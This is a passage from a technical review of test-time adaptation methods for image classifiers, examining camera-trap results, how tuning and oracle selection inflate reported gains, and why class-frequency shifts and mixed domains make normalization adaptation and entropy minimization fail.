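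With labels from all intervals, the recipe still did worse than the unadapted model on 72 of the 546 cameras. Most of those losses were five points or less. For 16 cameras with losses between five and ten points, Jeon and colleagues mainly blame blurred, badly exposed or noisy pictures. Another six cameras lost more than ten points because their training and test images differed sharply. At some of these, for example, most training pictures were taken during the day and most test pictures at night.

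Rare species are another weakness. On ten randomly chosen cameras, the researchers added back to the test the species that had too few images for training. The unadapted model scored 73.1%, and the recipe with past labels scored 73.4%. Training on labels from all intervals had given the best result on common species, but here it lowered the score to 66.8%.

Adaptation helps far more when nobody knows in advance which species live at a site. When the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark, the unadapted model's accuracy on the same ten cameras fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. The recipe with past labels reached 76.7%. Much of what the model learns from a camera's labels is probably which animals to expect there.

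A few months of labels may not be enough to improve accuracy. For eight cameras that ran for more than a year, Jeon and colleagues stopped the updates at different points and tested the model on all later intervals. Accuracy was 76.2% without updates, 73.1% when they stopped after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. The comparison is rough because the later figures cover fewer intervals.

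The newest model isn't always the best, because a season may resemble an earlier one more than the previous month. On another 50 cameras, choosing the best of all earlier models for each interval raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.1%. That choice used the true labels of the future images, so the gain is an upper limit on what a practical selection rule could achieve.

### What this means for adaptation without labels

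Jeon and colleagues did not test any method that adapts the model without labels, so their results aren't direct evidence against Tent, T3A or normalization adaptation. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, while Tent changes less than 1% of them and may do less damage. BioCLIP 2 is a transformer, so it probably has no batch-normalization layers to adapt.

The results still make it less likely that adaptation without labels would work. Pseudo-labeling one camera's images would involve the same shortage of rare species and the same changes from month to month, and some of the labels would be wrong. The improved recipe can't be used directly without labels, because balanced softmax needs the true number of images per species.

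This is consistent with the 2021 iWildCam result, where true labels helped a lot. Those labels came from more than 3,000 cameras, which together show many more animals and backgrounds than a single site.

One part of the 2026 study does use unlabeled images, to judge whether a model update is worthwhile before an ecologist pays for labels. In intervals where keeping the old model was better, updating reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3%. In intervals where updating was better, keeping the old model gave 64.6% accuracy instead of 89.6%.

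Jeon and colleagues tried two rules for deciding from the new images alone whether to update the model. One triggered an update when the model's average confidence was low, and the other when the new images' features were far from those of the known species. Both rules were right in only 47% to 48% of cases, where guessing would be right in half. Average confidence was also only moderately related to the unadapted model's accuracy at a site. Entropy minimization relies on confidence as a guide to which predictions are correct, but on these cameras confidence was a poor guide even to whether the model needed updating.

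## How far do tuning and scoring decide the result?

Poor settings can turn a method that gains accuracy into one that barely beats guessing. The differences among sensible settings are usually a few points, which is at least as large as most of the gains on natural images. The metric also matters, because the same update can raise accuracy and lower macro F1.

### Why settings are hard to choose

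Developers normally tune a model on labeled images like those it will be used on, but test-time adaptation has only unlabeled ones. Labeled images from the training domains are available, but the source model already handles those well, so they are little help in deciding how far it should change in a new domain. The number of settings to tune also varies by method. Zhao and colleagues count one for T3A, two for Tent and six for SHOT.

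A method's own loss is a poor substitute for labels when choosing settings, because the setting with the lowest entropy could produce a model that predicts the same class for every image. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared several ways of choosing settings without target labels and found a failure mode for each. A label-free measure matched oracle selection only for AdaContrast, and that measure needed the source data. Labeling a tiny set of test images worked better than the label-free measures. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers medical image segmentation, reports that entropy and similar signals fluctuate so much under domain shift that tuning by them gives unstable results across medical centers.

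Online adaptation makes the choice harder. With one step per batch, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the current batch, $L$ the method's loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. The model that meets the next batch carries the changes from all earlier ones, which Zhao and colleagues call batch dependency. A learning rate that is harmless for one batch can do damage over hundreds, so the best value depends on the length of the stream, which a developer may not know.

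Zhao and colleagues measured this in 2023 on CIFAR10-C, a set of small, artificially corrupted photographs in ten classes. A few extra steps per batch raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but further steps lowered it to 68.4% because the model had adapted too closely to earlier batches. They also tried penalizing changes to important parameters and randomly resetting some parameters to their original values. Both remedies reduced the problem somewhat but introduced more settings, and the results still varied widely with the learning rate and number of steps.

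### How much bad settings cost

On the same corrupted photographs, the wrong combination of learning rate and step count lowered Tent's accuracy by up to 59.2 points and SHOT's by up to 64.4. These are the worst cases in a grid of settings, but smaller mistakes also do considerable harm. Rusak and colleagues published their 2021 tuning results for a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet-C corruptions they had set aside for this purpose. The score is again the error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better, and it is 60.2 before any learning.

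| Method | Learning rate | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 0.0001 | 54.3 | 50.7 |
| Entropy minimization | 0.001 | 50.0 | 53.5 |
| Entropy minimization | 0.01 | 72.5 | 131.2 |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 0.0001 | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 0.001 | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Robust pseudo-labeling | 0.01 | 52.5 | 76.3 |

For entropy minimization, the middle learning rate works best after one pass, but the lowest rate works better after five. At the highest rate, the model is already much worse after one pass than it was before adaptation. Robust pseudo-labeling still works at that rate after one pass, but then it deteriorates too. Random variation explains almost none of these differences, since repeated runs with the best settings had a standard deviation of at most 0.04 points.

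The right learning rate also depends on the source model. For a ResNeXt-101, a larger network trained on ImageNet, raising the rate tenfold increased the score after one pass of entropy minimization from 43.0 to 92.2. For the same architecture trained on 3.5 billion other images, the same change lowered the score from 40.9 to 40.4.

Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, showed how such damage builds up on PACS. They trained a model only on photographs, then adapted it to art, cartoons and sketches in that order, without resetting it between domains. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent on each domain as it adapted to that domain.

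| Method | Art | Cartoon | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.4 | 28.0 | 42.9 |
| Normalization adaptation | 68.1 | 64.9 | 54.6 |
| Tent, one step per batch | 67.3 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| Tent, ten steps per batch | 67.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 |
| SAR, one step per batch | 66.8 | 63.8 | 49.6 |
| SAR, ten steps per batch | 69.4 | 68.3 | 49.0 |

Taking ten steps instead of one did not hurt Tent's accuracy on art, so a developer who checked the method on a few labeled art images would have seen no reason to prefer one step. But with ten steps, the model's accuracy was only 20.2% when it later reached the sketches, not far above the 14% expected from guessing. After the full stream, it had also lost much of its original ability to classify photographs, with accuracy falling from 99.7% to 62.6%.

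SAR did better with more steps on art and cartoons, so more steps are not always worse. But on sketches, both Tent and SAR did worse than normalization adaptation at either step count. Normalization adaptation has no learning steps, so it can't accumulate errors this way.

### What oracle selection does

Zhao and colleagues wanted to compare methods at their best instead of at arbitrary settings. Their oracle procedure works as follows for each batch:

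1. Save the current model as a candidate.
2. Adapt it to the batch one step at a time, saving the model after every step, for up to 50 steps (25 on large datasets).
3. Score every saved model on the batch with the true labels and select the best.
4. In online adaptation, pass the selected model on to the next batch. In episodic adaptation, return to the source model instead.

For online adaptation, they also searched for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps.

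No deployed system could use this procedure, because it needs the true labels to choose the predictions. The starting model is among the candidates, so the procedure can keep it whenever adapting would hurt. Tent starts from the recomputed normalization statistics, so episodic Tent should never do worse than normalization adaptation under this procedure. Part of its 1.5-point advantage on PACS may therefore come from the selection. Luck adds to the effect, because the best of 51 candidates will often include a few lucky correct predictions, and each one adds 1.6 points in a batch of 64 images.

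Zhao and colleagues used the true test labels to tune Tent and SHOT, but they chose the size of T3A's support sets with validation data from the training domains and used one fixed setting for normalization adaptation. The benchmark therefore probably overstates the advantage of Tent and SHOT over T3A on PACS.

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, scored by the error on the group of images where the model does worst. Online Tent lowered this error from 29.1% to 24.2%, but Zhao and colleagues note that Tent and SHOT can improve on this dataset only with impractical model selection.

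Oracle selection doesn't guarantee the best result over a whole stream. When Zhao and colleagues selected the best model for every batch, accuracy improved on the first few batches and then fell quickly. The model that scores highest on one batch may have adapted to it too closely to work well on the next, so they added the search over learning rates and step counts. Their online results are optimistic estimates of what a developer could achieve, but a different sequence of updates might do better.

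### Tuning on other data

Rusak and colleagues recommend choosing settings on corrupted photographs and using them unchanged on every other dataset. On ImageNet-D, they compared this with choosing the settings for each domain by performance on the other five. For robust pseudo-labeling with a ResNet-50, the published error scores are 76.1 when the settings were chosen on corrupted photographs and 81.3 when they were chosen on the other domains. For entropy minimization, the scores are 77.3 and 82.4.

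These five-point differences are probably not real, because the scores of 76.1 and 77.3 don't match the errors for the individual domains. With the recalculated scores, 81.1 and 82.4, the two ways of tuning give almost identical results. For EfficientNet-L2, whose scores do match its errors, tuning on the other domains was about two points worse, enough to make both learning methods harmful.

A learning rate tuned on the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C doesn't suit every method on other data. When *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* applied such a rate to other long streams, AdaContrast and RoTTA improved, but CoTTA did better with its default rate. With the learning rate chosen separately for each dataset using the true labels, some older methods could outperform the paper's new variants, so the ranking of methods depends partly on how they are tuned.

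### Tuning on iWildCam and FMoW

WILDS provides labeled validation domains, which should make tuning easier. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) tested how well this works for standard training without adaptation in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*. They saved many versions of the model during each training run and selected one by its score on the validation domains. The table shows their iWildCam results in percent. The validation and test images come from two different sets of cameras, neither used in training.

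| Version selected by | Validation accuracy | Validation macro F1 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 66.6 | 36.6 | 68.6 |
| Validation macro F1 | 64.1 | 38.3 | 69.0 |

Each metric favors a different version of the same model, so a study that reports both needs to select a version for each. The version that was 2.5 points more accurate on the validation cameras was no more accurate on the test cameras. Irie and colleagues point out that the two sets of cameras also differ from each other, so an improvement on one may not carry over to the other. Anyone who tunes an adaptation method on the validation cameras faces the same uncertainty.

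The validation scores were somewhat misleading on FMoW too. Irie and colleagues' first run had higher worst-region accuracy than the official baseline on the validation years (50.2% against 48.9%) but lower accuracy on the test years (31.4% against 32.3%).

Small changes to training had a larger effect than many specialized methods. Reducing the training batch from 64 images to 20 raised worst-region test accuracy from 31.4% to 34.4%. A higher learning rate and more frequent saving raised it to 34.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points over three runs. The published score for Fish, a training method designed for domain shift, was 34.6%. The same changes raised average test accuracy from 51.9% to 55.6%, more than three times the largest loss that adaptation caused on the FMoW test images. Adaptation can therefore appear to improve on a poorly tuned source model when better-tuned ordinary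 training would have achieved the same gain.

### When accuracy rises and macro F1 falls

The conflict between metrics is likely to be strong on camera-trap images because each camera records few species. Irie and colleagues found that half of the 323 iWildCam cameras had fewer than five of the 182 classes, and none had more than 24.

Suppose a camera takes 950 pictures of coyotes and 50 of gray foxes, which look similar. The source model classifies 900 of the coyotes and 40 of the foxes correctly, and it labels the rest as the other species. Adaptation then raises the model's confidence. Most of the low-confidence pictures show coyotes, so the model shifts toward predicting "coyote" for any low-confidence picture. It now classifies 945 coyotes correctly but only 10 foxes.

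F1 for a species is twice the number of pictures correctly classified as that species, divided by the sum of the number classified as it and the number that show it. Before adaptation, the model classified 90 pictures as foxes, 40 of them correctly, and 50 pictures showed foxes, so F1 for foxes was $2\times40/(90+50)=0.57$. After adaptation, the model classified 15 pictures as foxes, 10 of them correctly, so F1 fell to $2\times10/(15+50)=0.31$.

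| | Coyotes correct | Foxes correct | Accuracy | Coyote F1 | Fox F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 900 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 94.0% | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Adapted model | 945 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 95.5% | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The adapted model correctly classifies 45 more coyotes but 30 fewer foxes, so accuracy rises by 1.5 points while macro F1 falls by 13. A developer would therefore choose the adapted model when tuning for accuracy but keep the source model when tuning for macro F1. With 100 species instead of two, misclassifying these foxes would lower macro F1 by only about a quarter of a point. Macro F1 would drop by a large amount only if the model misclassified many rare species in this way.

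### What a fair comparison must report

Readers need to know which labels the researchers used to choose settings, what range of settings they tried, and whether they tuned every method equally thoroughly. The source model should be tuned as carefully as the adaptation methods. Results also depend on the batch size, the order and length of the test stream, the number of steps per batch, any resets, and variation between training runs. A study that reports two metrics should state which one is used for tuning.

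Computing time can change the ranking as well. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on ImageNet-C under different time limits. CMF, which won most often without a limit, lost in 211 of 240 timed evaluations. A slow method that can process only half of the incoming images has to be twice as accurate on those as the source model to match its overall accuracy.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 meet these requirements only in part. Tuning on test data remains common in machine learning, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) openly uses oracle selection for all the methods it compares. This is fairer than tuning only the new method, but it doesn't show what results a developer without labels would get.

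Implementations can also differ even when methods are tuned equally. In that paper, Tent leaves accuracy on Camelyon17 unchanged at 62.3%, although entropy minimization raised it by more than 20 points in earlier tests on the same dataset. Tuning with the true labels should have produced such a gain if one was available. Perhaps this version of Tent kept the stored normalization statistics, or the network had no batch normalization.

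*Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns recordings of brain activity, instead uses fixed settings based on each method's original defaults, because tuning on each dataset would leak information about the target labels. This is closer to real use, but defaults chosen for photographs may work better on EEG for some methods than for others.

Testing methods in a shared framework helps separate real progress from better tuning. *The Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared 15 methods for vision-language models on 15 datasets in one framework and found only limited gains over early work. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* examines tuning more directly. It reports results with default, transferred and oracle-selected learning rates, which shows how much each method depends on that choice.

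## Why do changed class frequencies make adaptation fail?

Without labels, a change in class frequencies can be mistaken for a change in how each class looks. If a new wildlife camera photographs mostly deer, the average features differ from those in training even when the lighting and equipment are identical. Normalization adaptation then removes a difference that the classifier relies on. A separate weakness of entropy minimization and pseudo-labeling is that both learn mostly from whichever class the model predicts most often.

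Changed class frequencies have very large effects in controlled tests. They are a plausible cause of the poor results on camera-trap images, but they explain little of the results on Office-Home, DomainNet and RxRx1.

### How a good classifier goes wrong

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, illustrated this problem using a classifier with one feature. Two classes, A and B, are equally common in training. The feature is normally distributed within each class, with variance 1 and a mean of −2 for A and +2 for B. The classifier predicts A when the feature is below zero and B when it is above zero, and it misclassifies 2.3% of images.

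Now suppose that A makes up 7/8 of the test images. Neither class looks any different, so the classifier is still wrong for only 2.3% of them. But the mean of the feature has moved from zero to

$$\mu_t = \tfrac{7}{8}(-2)+\tfrac{1}{8}(2) = -1.5$$

Normalization adaptation restores the mean to zero, which adds 1.5 to every value. Class A now centers on −0.5 and class B on 3.5, while the classifier still divides them at zero. With $\Phi(z)$ as the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$, the new error is

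$$\tfrac{7}{8}\,\Phi(-0.5)+\tfrac{1}{8}\,\Phi(-3.5) \approx 0.27$$

Almost all of this 27% comes from the frequent class, because 31% of its images now fall on the wrong side of zero. Restoring the variance as well makes no difference, since stretching the values around zero doesn't change their sign.

If a new stain had lowered every value by 1.5, the mean would also have been −1.5, but in that case adding 1.5 would have restored the original values.

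The harm grows quickly with the imbalance. If A makes up a share $\pi$ of the test images, the correction moves the center of A to $-4(1-\pi)$ and the center of B to $4\pi$.

| Share of class A | New center of A | Error without adaptation | Error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60% | −1.6 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 75% | −1.0 | 2.3% | 11.9% |
| 87.5% | −0.5 | 2.3% | 27.0% |
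| 100% | 0.0 | 2.3% | 50.0% |

### Deep layers suffer more than shallow ones

Burns and Steinhardt then tested a real network with 37 batch-normalization layers on CIFAR10-C, a dataset of small corrupted photographs. With images from all ten classes, normalization adaptation raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. With images from only one class, but with the network still free to predict any of the ten, accuracy fell below 50%.

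Leaving the statistics of the last 16 layers unchanged prevented most of this loss, and accuracy stayed high even with a single class. Leaving the first layers unchanged did not help. Early layers mostly respond to edges and colors, which occur in every class, so their averages depend little on the mix of classes. A channel in a late layer may respond mainly to birds, so its average depends on how many birds the batch contains. The difference between early and late layers was smaller on TinyImageNet-C, which has more classes.

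A developer could therefore adapt only the early layers, which seems well suited to changes in color or texture. The developer would then also have to choose, without labels, how many layers to adapt.

*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar pattern on field photographs from three datasets. It measures the mismatch in class frequencies by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class shares. The larger the mismatch, the more normalization adaptation tended to lower macro F1 (a rank correlation of 0.62). Adaptation lowered macro F1 in every case for a ResNet-50, which has about 53 batch-normalization layers, and lowered it more than for two networks with 26 and 30 such layers. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

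### Imbalanced training, changed frequencies and runs of one class

People use "class imbalance" for three situations that affect adaptation differently.

**Imbalance in the training data** does not distort the normalization statistics if the test data have the same imbalance. In the example above, if 7/8 of the training images came from class A, the stored mean would be −1.5, and recomputing it on the test data would give the same value. The classifier may still favor common classes, however, and training it on its own predictions can strengthen that bias.

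In 2023, Zhao and colleagues studied this bias by training only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network on data with skewed class frequencies, then testing the network on CIFAR10-C with various mixes of classes. The table gives the errors in percent.

| Class frequencies in the test data | Source model | Normalization adaptation | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same skew as in training | 12.6 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 22.0 |
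| Different, equally strong skew | 96.5 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 95.0 | 96.0 |
| Milder skew | 79.9 | 85.8 | 84.4 | 72.1 | 77.5 |
| All classes equally common | 76.1 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 67.4 | 74.8 |

Normalization adaptation and Tent helped only when the training and test data had the same class frequencies. Zhao and colleagues call the improvements in other cases marginal at best, but SHOT reduced the error by 8.7 points when all classes were equally common in the test data. SHOT's loss favors balanced predictions, which suits such data.

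A change in class frequencies at test time is label shift in the usual sense. Collecting more test images doesn't solve the problem, because a larger sample only estimates the wrong mean more precisely.

**Runs of one class**, such as bursts of camera-trap images, can skew each batch even when the overall class frequencies haven't changed. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on CIFAR10-C, normalization adaptation lowered the error from 44.3% to 27.5% when images arrived in random order, but raised it to 79.9% when similar classes arrived together. NOTE, which keeps a memory of recent images balanced by predicted class, had an error of 25.7% with similar classes together. T3A, which doesn't change the normalization statistics, stayed close to the source model at 43.2%.

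### A test of label shift alone

Zhao and colleagues also adapted models to clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so that only the class frequencies changed. They drew the frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. At $\alpha=0.01$, one class usually supplies nearly all the images. The table gives the 2023 errors in percent.

| Method | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
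|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7.8 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Normalization adaptation | 77.8 | 64.5 | 18.2 |
| Tent, online | 76.3 | 62.2 | 16.2 |
| SHOT, episodic | 10.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| SHOT, online | 39.1 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
| T3A | 15.9 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| NOTE, online | 9.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| MEMO, episodic | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

Normalization adaptation raised the error by 70 points on the most skewed streams. Tent did about as badly because it starts from the same recomputed statistics, and its learning step could not correct them. SHOT did far worse when it carried its changes from batch to batch, which suggests that its errors accumulated.

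MEMO's nearly perfect score is misleading. MEMO trains the model to make confident predictions, and when almost every example in a batch belongs to one class, moving all predictions to the leading class is usually correct. The model then resets before this can hurt the next batch. Zhao and colleagues also used the true labels to choose the number of steps.

The test also overstates how much label shift hurts adaptation in ordinary use. The photographs were clean, so adaptation had no change in appearance to correct and could hardly improve accuracy. Error would probably have risen somewhat even without label shift. On CIFAR10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs with no deliberate change in class frequencies, normalization adaptation raised the error from 12.8% to 19.0%, about half of the 12-point rise at $\alpha=1$.

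### How learning drifts toward frequent classes

Entropy minimization can favor frequent classes even if the normalization statistics are correct. With two classes, let $s$ be the model's score for A minus its score for B, so that the probability of A is $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. A step toward lower entropy changes $s$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial s} = s\,p(1-p)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The expression is positive when A leads and negative when B leads, so each image's prediction moves toward its own leading class. Tent's parameters are shared, however, and a change that raises $s$ for one image often raises it for others.

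Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.8 for seven images in a batch and 0.3 for the eighth, which actually shows B. Each of the seven contributes 0.22 toward A, for a total of 1.55, while the eighth contributes 0.18 toward B. If the update could change only one shared offset, all eight predictions would move toward A. After enough steps, the eighth would switch to A and start to reinforce the error. Tent can change many scales and shifts, so it can sometimes separate the two groups, but the total still favors A.

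*DELTA* (2023) also argues that adaptation based on unbalanced predictions favors the dominant classes. In the extreme case, according to *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), the model assigns every image to the dominant class. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) found a related drift when models separate an object from its background, where either can cover most of the image.

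Collapse can also happen without class imbalance. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports it on heavily corrupted ImageNet photographs shown in random order. The gradients grew suddenly, then faded as the model came to predict a single class, so a few noisy images may be enough to start the collapse.

Pseudo-labels can also be less reliable for rare classes, even when the model is equally accurate on every class. If a model classifies 90 images of A and 10 of B with 90% accuracy on each class, it labels 82 images A, of which 81 are correct, and 18 images B, of which 9 are correct. Half the images the model then trains on as B are actually A. A confidence threshold helps only if it removes more wrong labels than right ones, and it may discard most of the rare class.

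SHOT favors balanced predictions, which prevents collapse but causes the opposite error here. To predict 50 images of each class, the model would have to label at least 40 images of A as B.

These mechanisms also harm different classes. Recomputed statistics mainly hurt the frequent class in Burns and Steinhardt's example, so accuracy falls sharply, while drift toward the majority mainly hurts the rare classes.

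### RLSbench: label shift on realistic datasets

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) combined label shift with changes in appearance and compared 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, including Office-Home, DomainNet, FMoW and Camelyon17. For each pair of source and target domains, it kept the target's own class frequencies in one setting and drew new ones from a Dirichlet distribution in four others. The Dirichlet parameters are the original class frequencies multiplied by $\alpha$, so the values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues.

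Garg and colleagues trained the source model for Office-Home only on product pictures and the one for DomainNet only on photographs. They adapted the models on 80% of the target images and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They used held-out source images to decide when to stop training, which avoids oracle selection.

On the image datasets, changing the class frequencies had little effect at $\alpha=10$ and $\alpha=3$. At $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, every method performed worse, and all except Noisy Student often fell below the source model.

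Garg and colleagues paired the methods with two existing corrections.

**Resampling** is meant to restore balanced classes before adaptation. The source model predicts a class for every target image, and the method then adapts to a new sample in which all predicted classes are equally common. In the two-class example, where the raw mean was −1.5, resampling by the classifier's predictions gives a mean of about −0.12. This would reduce the error of normalization adaptation from 27% to 2.8%. Resampling works here because the classifier was already good. On DomainNet's quick drawings, where most predictions are wrong, balancing the predictions does little to balance the true classes.

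**Reweighting** adjusts the adapted model's outputs. If $f_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $\hat{p}_j$ the estimated share of that class in the target data, the new probability is

$$f'_j = \frac{\hat{p}_j f_j}{\sum_k \hat{p}_k f_k}$$

This form assumes that the training classes were balanced. The method estimates the target class shares from the model's error rates on labeled source images. Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of the source images in both A and B, and labels 66% of the target images A. Then the true share $\pi$ of A should satisfy $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.66$, so $\pi=0.7$.

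The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same in the new domain. If the model is right for only 70% of each class there, the same 66% of predictions means that A makes up 90% of the images, not the estimated 70%. The method also needs labeled source data to measure the error rates, though a developer could do this before deployment and store the rates with the model.

### What the corrections recover

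The table gives the 2023 accuracies in percent, averaged over all class-frequency settings. The averages also include held-out source-domain images as one of the targets, so they mix easy and hard cases.

| Dataset | Source model | Normalization adaptation | With resampling | With reweighting | With both | Tent | Tent with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 59.4 | 60.6 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.4 |
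| DomainNet | 50.5 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| FMoW | 69.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 77.0 | 85.7 | 88.5 | 85.9 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| All 11 image datasets | 68.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 71.1 |

Garg and colleagues write that the corrections seem to help on all datasets. For normalization adaptation and Tent, their figures support this on Camelyon17 but not on Office-Home or DomainNet, where using both corrections slightly lowered average accuracy. The corrections may still help on those two datasets when the shift is severe, since the averages include milder settings in which reweighting can do harm. Results for the severe Office-Home settings are also likely to be noisy, because a domain has about 60 images per class and a test set made from a fifth of them can't contain many images of the dominant class.

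Camelyon17 shows the effect most clearly. Adding entropy minimization to normalization adaptation improved the score by 3.6 points with the dataset's normal class frequencies in a 2021 test by Rusak and colleagues. With changed frequencies, Tent scored 3.2 points lower than normalization adaptation. Resampling reduced that gap to 0.7 points, so drift toward the frequent class probably caused most of it.

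The corrections recovered much less on FMoW. Reweighting regained about half of the 3.5 points that normalization adaptation had lost, but using both corrections regained almost nothing. Reweighting the unadapted source model's predictions worked best, raising accuracy from 69.0% to 70.3%. On DomainNet and Office-Home, this lowered accuracy by 2.3 and 1.5 points, probably because a change of style alters which classes the model confuses and so makes the estimated class frequencies wrong.

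Reweighting also makes the model more likely to predict the classes it estimates to be common. That suits accuracy, the metric RLSbench uses, but could lower macro F1 on a dataset such as iWildCam.

### Later remedies

*DELTA* introduced DOT in 2023, a correction that keeps a running estimate of how often the model predicts each class and gives images from frequently predicted classes less weight in the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* found that both DOT and SAR, which discards images with very uncertain predictions, did better than Tent. SAR was more stable with small batches and strong imbalance.

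Newer methods apply the same balancing idea at other points in the process. *pFedBBN* (2025) changes the normalization layer itself. It uses pseudo-labels to keep a running mean and variance for each class, then gives all classes equal weight in the overall statistics. For the mean this amounts to

$$\mu_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. A class that is absent from the current batch still counts through its earlier images, so the method can handle both changed frequencies and runs of one class. Like resampling, it depends on reasonably accurate pseudo-labels.

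Another option is to avoid batch statistics. Group and layer normalization compute the mean and variance within each image, so the other images in the batch don't affect them. Niu and colleagues found adaptation more stable in networks that use these layers, but entropy minimization could still collapse. In 2025 they extended SAR to SAR², which stores an average feature vector for each class. It penalizes the model for confidently predicting any one class from the center of these averages, where every class has equal weight however many images it has. On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, SAR² was 21.9 points more accurate than SAR under continuous adaptation with imbalanced label shift.

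*Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) changes the loss instead. Tsallis entropy, $(1-\sum_c p_c^{\,q})/(q-1)$, approaches ordinary entropy as $q$ approaches 1, and other values change how strongly uncertain predictions count. The method estimates a separate $q$ for each class using logit adjustment, which corrects the scores for biased class frequencies. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* combines class-balanced pseudo-supervision with limits on how much the model may change.

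### Which results can label shift explain?

Garg and colleagues had to create the shifts in class frequencies in RLSbench artificially because the standard versions of its datasets contain "minor to no shift" of this kind. The failures in RLSbench therefore show what could happen in deployment, but they don't explain earlier results on the same datasets with their usual test images.

Office-Home and DomainNet gained little from normalization adaptation even in tests with the standard class frequencies, so label shift is unlikely to be the main reason for the small gains. A single batch can still have an unusual mix of classes, especially in DomainNet, which has 345, but this also happens when the overall frequencies don't change.

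Some evidence suggests that label shift matters on **PACS**, which is not part of RLSbench. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced DART, which corrects predictions for changed class frequencies, and tested it on all twelve pairs of PACS styles. DART raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 76.4% with normalization adaptation, and from 76.8% to 81.6% with Tent. The gains with normalization adaptation were largest for models trained on sketches, at 14.7 points on art and 16.2 on photographs. For models trained on photographs, DART gained 8.1 points on sketches but lost 3.0 on cartoons. This pattern would fit if sketches had a different mix of classes from the other styles. Without DART, normalization adaptation still gained an average of 11.8 points over the source model, so any such difference reduces the benefit on PACS but does not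 eliminate it.

**Camelyon17 and RxRx1** have steady class frequencies by design, so the failure on the WILDS version of RxRx1 needs another explanation.

In FMoW, class frequencies change little overall but differ between regions, so label shift could contribute to losses in some regions. Label shift probably isn't the main problem, because the corrections for it in RLSbench never brought normalization adaptation back to the level of the source model.

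iWildCam and TerraIncognita fit the explanation best. Each camera records only a few species, so adapting to one camera at a time sharply changes the mix of classes. Tent-BN's failure on TerraIncognita also fits, because it normalizes the final features, which are in the part of the network that Burns and Steinhardt found most sensitive to label shift.

This evidence is indirect, because RLSbench includes neither dataset. A better test would compute each camera's normalization statistics twice, once from its ordinary images and once from a sample class-balanced using the true labels. If the balanced sample removed the loss, class frequencies would be the cause. Cameras with only one or two species would still be a problem, because resampling can't supply the missing classes.

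## Why does mixing several domains remove the gain?

Normalization adaptation applies the same correction to every image in a batch. If the batch mixes domains that differ from the training data in different ways, the correction is a compromise that may suit none of them. Tent can also carry changes it learned on one domain over to the next.

Rusak and colleagues suggested that mixing domains explains why adaptation failed on RxRx1 and FMoW, but the evidence is mostly against this. In a test designed around single-domain batches, normalization adaptation still reduced accuracy on satellite images, and reduced it far more on cell and camera-trap images.

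### One correction for two shifts

Burns and Steinhardt describe the ideal case for normalization adaptation. The shift turns every value $x$ in a channel into $ax+b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for all images and all positions within an image. Matching the old mean and variance then reverses the shift exactly.

Now suppose that each domain $d$ has its own shift $b_d$ and supplies a share $w_d$ of the batch. The batch mean moves by the weighted average of the shifts. Subtracting that average leaves domain $d$ with an error of

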